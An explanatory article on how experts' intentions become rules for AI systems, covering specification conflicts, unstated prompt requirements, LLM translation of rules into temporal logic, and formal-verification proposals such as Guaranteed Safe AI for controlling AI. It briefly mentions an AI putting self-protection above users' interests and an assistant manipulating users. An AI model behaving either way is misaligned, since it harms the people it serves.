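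The rewritten rule is probably interpreted more consistently because it demands less. A strict reader could fail a soup recipe under the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but no sensible reader would think the recipe promotes torture. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a match with the author's intent. It is easy to make a rule more consistent by changing what it requires. Every model would probably read "must not suggest a dose for anyone under 18" the same way, but applying that rule produced the wrong verdict on 58 of the pharmacist's 100 requests.

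### Stress tests of a published specification

Rules can also conflict with each other. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts on a large scale:

1. They took a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs.
2. For each pair, they had a model write a request in which the two values conflict, along with versions in which the user clearly favors one side. This produced more than 410,000 usable requests, of which they analyzed about 300,000.
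3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests.
4. Another model scored how strongly each answer favored each value, from 0 to 6. A large spread in the scores meant that the models disagreed.

More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among models. Because the companies train their models on different rules, this number does not measure contradictions in any specification.

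The more relevant test checked only five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. Three models from different companies judged whether each answer complied. If all five OpenAI models break a rule on the same request, the rule may be impossible to follow. All five did so on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests on which they had disagreed. In some cases, the Model Spec required models both to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid causing harm, so helping and refusing each broke a rule. These rates overstate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers designed every request to create a conflict. Some failures may also be due to the models rather than the specification.

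Pairs of AI judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model provided one. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. The rule about factual accuracy didn't specify whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy. Human readers were similarly divided over whether "if" also means "only if", so better models alone may not resolve these disagreements.

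### What prompts leave unsaid

A model may do what a prompt's author wanted even when the prompt doesn't state it. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each task. Each prompt stated ten of them, and the researchers checked whether the models' answers also met the other ten.

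In 41% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Models did best on formatting requirements (71%) and much worse on requirements that apply only under certain conditions (23%), such as mentioning visas only if the trip is international. The pharmacist's rule is also conditional.

Unstated requirements were also less stable. When a newer model version replaced an older one, 5.9% of unstated requirements became at least 20% less likely to be met, almost twice the rate for stated ones. A hospital could therefore lose an unstated safeguard when its model is updated, even if nobody changes its rules.

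Stating every requirement also made the models less reliable at meeting each one. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met about 99% of requirements when the prompt contained only one, but with 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85% and Llama 80%. Today's models are much better at following long instructions, so the loss is probably smaller now. The strongest model in the study, o3-mini, guessed about a fifth more of the unstated requirements than Llama did, so today's models are probably also better at guessing what people leave out.

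### Rules or judgment

This improvement supports an argument for writing fewer rules. If a capable model can infer what the author meant, gaps in the rules do less harm than they would in a rule engine. A model that can infer why children's doses depend on weight may well flag a toddler's weight from eight months ago, even if the rule only requires a recorded weight. Judgment also helps when a rule is worded too broadly. For example, a model that follows the purpose of a rule against legal advice would still tell a tenant to attend an eviction hearing. On this view, experts should explain what they want to achieve rather than try to list every case.

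If a specification relies on the model's judgment, that judgment determines what happens in exactly the cases the expert did not foresee. The expert has recorded no verdict on those cases and may never learn how the model handled them. The model's judgment may also change with the next version. Yang and colleagues' results support this concern, since models were worst at inferring conditional requirements, which often cover unusual cases. A model's choice can also be sensible but wrong for a particular hospital, or match the view of only one half of a divided profession.

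But a literal rule engine also has to do something in unforeseen cases. It would let the toddler's dose through because a weight is on record. So a fair comparison is between the model's judgment and the incomplete rule applied literally. Judgment will probably do better in most cases, but it is harder to predict and test in advance.

Developers combine the two approaches. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic generally favors good judgment over strict rules, and explains the reasons for the rules it does include. For example, it worries that training a model to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the user, could teach the model to care more about protecting itself than about the user. The constitution also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping anyone build biological weapons.

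OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on explicit rules, but it also leaves room for judgment. Some of its rules are fixed, while others are defaults that businesses or users can change. It tells models to follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions. In October 2025, OpenAI added a rule that models should pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk, but the model still has to decide what counts as a sign.

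Anthropic considers firm rules most useful when mistakes would be severe, when judgment may be unreliable, or when people would otherwise try to manipulate the model. Dosing children meets at least the first condition, so the pharmacist could set a firm rule against suggesting a dose without a weight recorded in the last three months, and let the model decide how to ask the nurse for a current weight.

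## Translating expert intent into formal constraints with language models

A separate program can enforce a firm rule about children's weights more reliably than a model that only has the rule in its instructions. But the program needs the rule in logic or code, which the pharmacist can't write. Many researchers therefore propose that the expert describe the rule in ordinary English and a language model translate it. The pharmacist would only have to answer questions and check the result.

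### From an English sentence to a formula

The invented example below combines steps from several recent systems, few of which include all five. The pharmacist starts with the original sentence: the assistant must not suggest a dose for a child unless the child's weight is recorded.

1. The model asks clarifying questions. The pharmacist answers that a child is anyone under 16 and that a weight is good for three months. The model doesn't ask whether repeating an existing prescription counts as suggesting a dose.
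2. The model chooses propositions, which are basic statements that software can check. Here `dose` means that the reply contains a dose, `child` means that the patient is under 16, and `current_weight` means that somebody entered a weight in the last three months.
3. The model writes the formula `always (if (dose and child) then current_weight)`.
4. The model puts the formula back into English, which researchers call back-translation: "Whenever the assistant suggests a dose for a child, the child has a current weight."
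5. Software makes up test cases, and the pharmacist judges them. The pharmacist would forbid a dose for a five-year-old with no weight and for a toddler whose weight a nurse entered eight months ago, but allow one for a child with a weight from last week. The formula gives the same verdicts.

The rule has passed every check, but it has two faults, both from the second step. The formula forbids any reply that contains a dose for an unweighed child, including one that repeats an old prescription, which the pharmacist would have allowed. The formula also uses the date the weight was entered instead of the date the child was weighed. If a nurse today copies from a letter a weight measured eight months ago, the toddler can get a dose based on it.

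The later steps are unlikely to expose the second fault. A pharmacist who reads "current weight" will naturally think of a recent weighing. The software builds its test cases by varying what the propositions mention (the patient's age, the dose and the date of entry), so the tests are unlikely to include an old weight that was entered recently. Showing each proposition's definition next to the back-translation would help, as long as the pharmacist reads the definition.

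A model can also make a mistake in the third step, such as writing `always (if (child and current_weight) then dose_allowed)`, which sounds much like the original sentence but forbids nothing.

### How often models get the formula right

Earlier translation software needed carefully prepared input. *From Natural Language descriptions to executable scenarios* (Pogrebezky, 2017) automatically translated controlled English into live sequence charts, and scored 95% on a measure combining precision and recall, on a small set of scenarios by human experts. Later systems did very well at translating into temporal logic, but *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found that they depended on input whose propositions had already been identified.

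In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (August 2026) took 15 requirements, as people had originally written them, from seven real software documents and gave them to six models: GPT 5.2, GPT 5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B. Each model translated each requirement five times in separate sessions, producing 450 formulas, which the researchers judged by hand.

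On a single try, success rates ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2, and about a quarter of all the formulas were wrong. With five tries, each model produced at least one correct formula for 87% to 93% of the requirements. The extra tries help only if someone can tell which of the five formulas is correct, which a pharmacist probably can't do.

The most common faults were missing logic (32 cases), where the formula left out part of the requirement, and wrongly formed propositions (29). In 23 cases, the formula could be satisfied even when someone had broken the rule. Only two faults were syntax errors, which software catches most easily. Some models also defined separate propositions for a condition and its opposite, such as a successful connection and an unsuccessful one. A program that treats these as unrelated could accept a record in which both are true.

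The hardest requirement, which resembled the pharmacist's, allowed a manual override except under two special conditions. Only 17% of its translations were right. A typical wrong formula permitted the override when neither condition held but didn't forbid it when one did. Another requirement allowed only the person who started a call to talk, while everyone else could only listen. Many translations covered the speaker or the listeners but not both, and 27% were right. Length mattered less than whether the sentence already had the structure of a formula. All 30 translations were correct for a long requirement about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens.

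Fifteen requirements are a small sample, and the researchers judged the formulas by their own reading of the requirements because they could not ask the original writers. Stronger models have also come out since. Still, exceptions and permissions are common in the rules that doctors and lawyers write, so these failures matter more than the average.

An earlier study, *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), used 112 requirements from two aerospace systems and found that models were good at extracting propositions but had trouble combining them. In one case, the formula required an output to change at the exact moment the system entered a mode, though the requirement did not demand this. The two studies' findings may differ only because they had different standards for a good proposition. Newcomb and Ochoa wanted propositions that engineers could reuse in other rules.

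Accuracy varies so much between tests that a single figure means little:

- Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 1,475 formulas, most of them from random structures, and tested whether models could recover them from English descriptions. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 recovered 69% and GPT-5.5 67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, and some were far more tangled than any hospital rule.
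- Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, used 500 requirements for cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. Four recent Qwen models got between 81% and 89% right on the first try.
- *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a specialized system that produced well-formed formulas 94% of the time, but only 28% of its formulas had the intended meaning.

Some errors in these tests come from flaws in the English. When no model could translate one of Bayat and colleagues' paraphrases, people checked the paraphrase and corrected it if necessary. They rewrote 29% of all the paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points. In Ye and Yin's test, 43 of the 500 requirements lacked something a formula needs, such as a time limit. A model that translated everything else perfectly but never guessed a missing detail correctly would score 91%, so the best models may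 already be close to what anyone can do without asking the person who wrote the requirements.

### Questions before the translation

*ClarifySTL* (2026) describes software that checks requirements for vague or ambiguous wording and generates questions about it before translating them into formulas. Using the answers, it produced correct formulas for 91.5% to 98.4% of the faulty requirements, depending on the type of fault. When Claude 4 Sonnet generated its own questions, the figures were between 61% and 82%.

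The ten people who answered the software's questions were graduate students and researchers with at least three years' experience of the logic involved. They knew what a formula must specify, so they could probably guess why the software was asking. A pharmacist without this background might answer "How recent must the weight be?" with "recent enough to be safe", and the software would have to ask again.

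Most of the faults that the software learned to find were also artificial. A language model had made clear requirements vague, for example by changing "speed exceeds 50" to "speed is high". These examples are good practice for finding missing numbers. The pharmacist's "recorded" isn't vague in the same way, because software can easily check whether a record exists. But the sentence doesn't say how old the weight can be, and a detector that looks for vague wording might not flag that omission.

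A model can also lead a longer interview. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people recruited online about topics such as when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. Some versions asked open questions, while others asked about borderline cases. The model then predicted each person's verdicts on new cases. Its predictions were often at least as good as those it made from instructions people wrote themselves, and people generally found the interviews no more tiring than writing.

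This design is unusual because it compares the result with the author's own verdicts on unseen cases, as with the pharmacist's 100 requests. But the topics needed no professional knowledge, and the model worked from the interview text, so nobody had to check a formula. The surgeons remembered more when someone asked them structured questions, which suggests that interviews would help experts too. It is unclear whether a model knows enough about a particular ward to ask the right questions.

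### Reading the formula back

Ye and Yin built their system around back-translation. The user reads an English version of the formula and either accepts it or explains what is wrong, for up to ten rounds. In one example, a simulated user wanted a blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The model wrote a formula with "eventually" instead of "always", which was translated back into English as the blind being closed "at some point" in the next 300 seconds. The simulated user objected, and the second formula was correct.

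With this kind of feedback, the four recent models improved from 81–89% to 98–99%. Most of these tests replaced the user with software that had been given the intended meaning of the requirement. When experts checked 634 formulas that the software had accepted, they found only five wrong. The results show that models can use good corrections, but leave open whether people will supply them.

Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with real users, using 40 requirements and seven models. Users accepted a formula in 202 sessions, including 154 of the 160 with the four recent models. Acceptance is a weak measure of success because a user who approves every formula will have a perfect acceptance rate. Ye and Yin do not describe the users' backgrounds or report how many accepted formulas were correct.

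In a simulation from the same paper, a careless user wrongly accepted a formula 10% of the time. A small, older model then appeared to succeed 92% of the time, but only 62.5% of its formulas were correct, compared with 76% when the user was careful. The strongest model's accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 97.4%, because it made fewer mistakes for the user to miss.

Real reviewers may miss far more than 10%. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment approved about half of the wrong conditions they saw. If a model gets 11 of 100 rules wrong and the pharmacist approves half of the wrong ones, five or six faulty rules will go into use. The programmers were reading code, though, and a pharmacist reading plain English might do better.

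Checking a formula by reading its English back-translation works only if the English is faithful to the formula. Ye and Yin describe a correct formula for charging a battery whenever solar generation is greater than demand. The back-translation rendered "greater than" as "not equal to", so the simulated user rejected the formula ten times in a row.

The opposite error is more dangerous. One of their examples requires a car's hazard lights to start flashing within half a second whenever the driver presses a switch or the car places an emergency call. The software accepted the seventh version, but the formula printed in the paper has no "always", so it covers only the first moment. The paper summarizes the back-translation as "both rules must hold", and few readers would notice from this that the rules stop applying after the first moment. Leaving out "always" was also the most common mistake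 Greenman and colleagues' students made when writing formulas.

### Judging examples

Test cases avoid this problem because the pharmacist judges what happens to a patient instead of a description of the formula. The best evidence for them is still the TiCoder study, which Lahiri's article on intent formalization summarizes. Lahiri describes the 15 participants as professional developers, but *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), the original paper, reports that most were PhD students and all could program.

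Each participant did three tasks, each of which was to find the one correct program among five short ones. The correct program came from a collection of programming problems, and a model generated the four faulty ones. The 84% success rate with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it, came from tasks in which participants first judged whether two example results were correct, and the software discarded programs inconsistent with their answers. When participants had to supply the results themselves, their success rate was 64%, which was not significantly better than the 40% without TiCoder.

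One example shows why supplying an answer is harder than judging one. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the answer 0 agreed that it was right, but half of the participants who had to give the answer themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved 3 if the software had suggested it. So the pharmacist may find it easier to judge a proposed verdict than to supply one, but may also be too willing to accept a wrong one.

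In this method, a wrong answer makes the software discard every program that behaves correctly on that example. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a question. Even prepared examples can be wrong. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, found a set of tests in which somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25.

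### A product for policy staff

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, already sells a version of this pipeline. Its Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with a company's rules, such as an airline's rules on changing the name on a ticket. The company uploads a document, and the software splits it into small units, translates each into logic and combines them. The company's staff can then edit the rules and variables, and save test questions to run again after each change.

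AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a "fidelity report" for subject matter experts who don't know formal logic. The report scores how accurately the formal rules represent the source document and links each rule and variable to the statements behind it. This should make it much easier for a compliance officer to notice that the software has turned "within 24 hours" into "after 24 hours".

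The report compares the logic with the document, not with what the document's author wanted. A faithful translation of a faulty policy would still score well, so the expert has to validate the document too.

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy", which refers to detecting correct answers from a language model, according to its *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* limits the figure further, to cases where the translation into logic is unambiguous. The figure is a claim about how well the software applies a policy, and doesn't measure whether the rules are accurate or how often policy staff notice a wrong one. In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), AWS warns that results depend on how well the customer has defined the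 policy.

The newer workflows also propose repairs when a test fails, and the customer approves each one. The tests matter more in these workflows because the software changes the rules to fit them. The smart-home experiments suggest that approval is a weak safeguard, because people given a choice of repairs often picked a wrong one.

### When proofs become cheap

For decades, the main obstacle to formal verification was the effort of writing proofs. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first fixed bugs it had found.

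The properties being proved matter as much as the number of libraries. One proof shows that certain test programs, built from a library for a type of computer chip, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Programmers largely agree on what a memory error is, and the same definition works for thousands of programs, so nobody had to interview an expert about each library. A safe dose has no such standard definition. If proofs take almost no effort to produce, most of the remaining work in verifying the hospital's assistant will be deciding what to prove.

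The limits of a proof are also easier to overlook for someone who does not program. This proof covers only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, and inputs up to a certain size. A programmer will probably understand what that leaves out, but a hospital manager who hears that the dosing software is "mathematically proved" may not ask which doses the proof covers.

Models can also draft specifications, and they do this best when the source is already precise. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system that turned the published standards for 20 network formats into formal specifications and then into verified programs for reading those formats. Engineers had written those standards so that strangers could build compatible software from them, and few hospital policies are nearly as detailed.

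### AI with formal safety guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the same approach to control powerful AI systems, with a design that has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability of harm under that model.

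For the pharmacist's assistant, the specification might be that no child receives more than a certain amount of paracetamol per kilogram of body weight per day. The world model would have to include nurses who mistype a weight and parents who have already given a dose at home. If it leaves out the parents, a child can still get too much even if the proof is valid.

The design needs experts to state what counts as harm and to notice what is missing from a description of their own field. Both tasks are harder than checking a single rule. Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect one specification to cover everything people value from the start, and they think guarantees could come first in narrow applications.

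Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas. The original plan included tools for people from different fields to build and review world models and specifications with AI assistance. In 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a dedicated organization to build the AI component because general-purpose models were improving so quickly, and it shifted the emphasis to the mathematical tools. This change fits the view that writing proofs will not be the bottleneck for long, but it makes the programme more dependent on good specifications.

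Critics doubt that the approach can address the harms people worry about most. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof gives strong guarantees about symbols but much weaker ones about the physical world, because nobody can model something like the human body in enough detail.

Another objection is that many harms are hard to define formally. Suppose a specification forbids an assistant from manipulating its users. The sentence "Your family would be relieved if you saw a doctor" could be kind advice to one patient and emotional pressure on another. Even clinicians often disagreed about which of ChatGPT's responses to distressed users were desirable, and a formula would have to classify every such case. A trained model could be used to classify responses as manipulative or not, but the proof would then be only as reliable as the model's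 classifications.

Supporters can answer that a partial guarantee is still worth having. A limit on milligrams per kilogram would stop a tenfold overdose however persuasive the assistant was, and pharmacists already work with such limits. The objection is strongest against claims that a whole AI system is safe and much weaker against a dose limit, where the difficult part is making sure the calculation uses the child's current weight.
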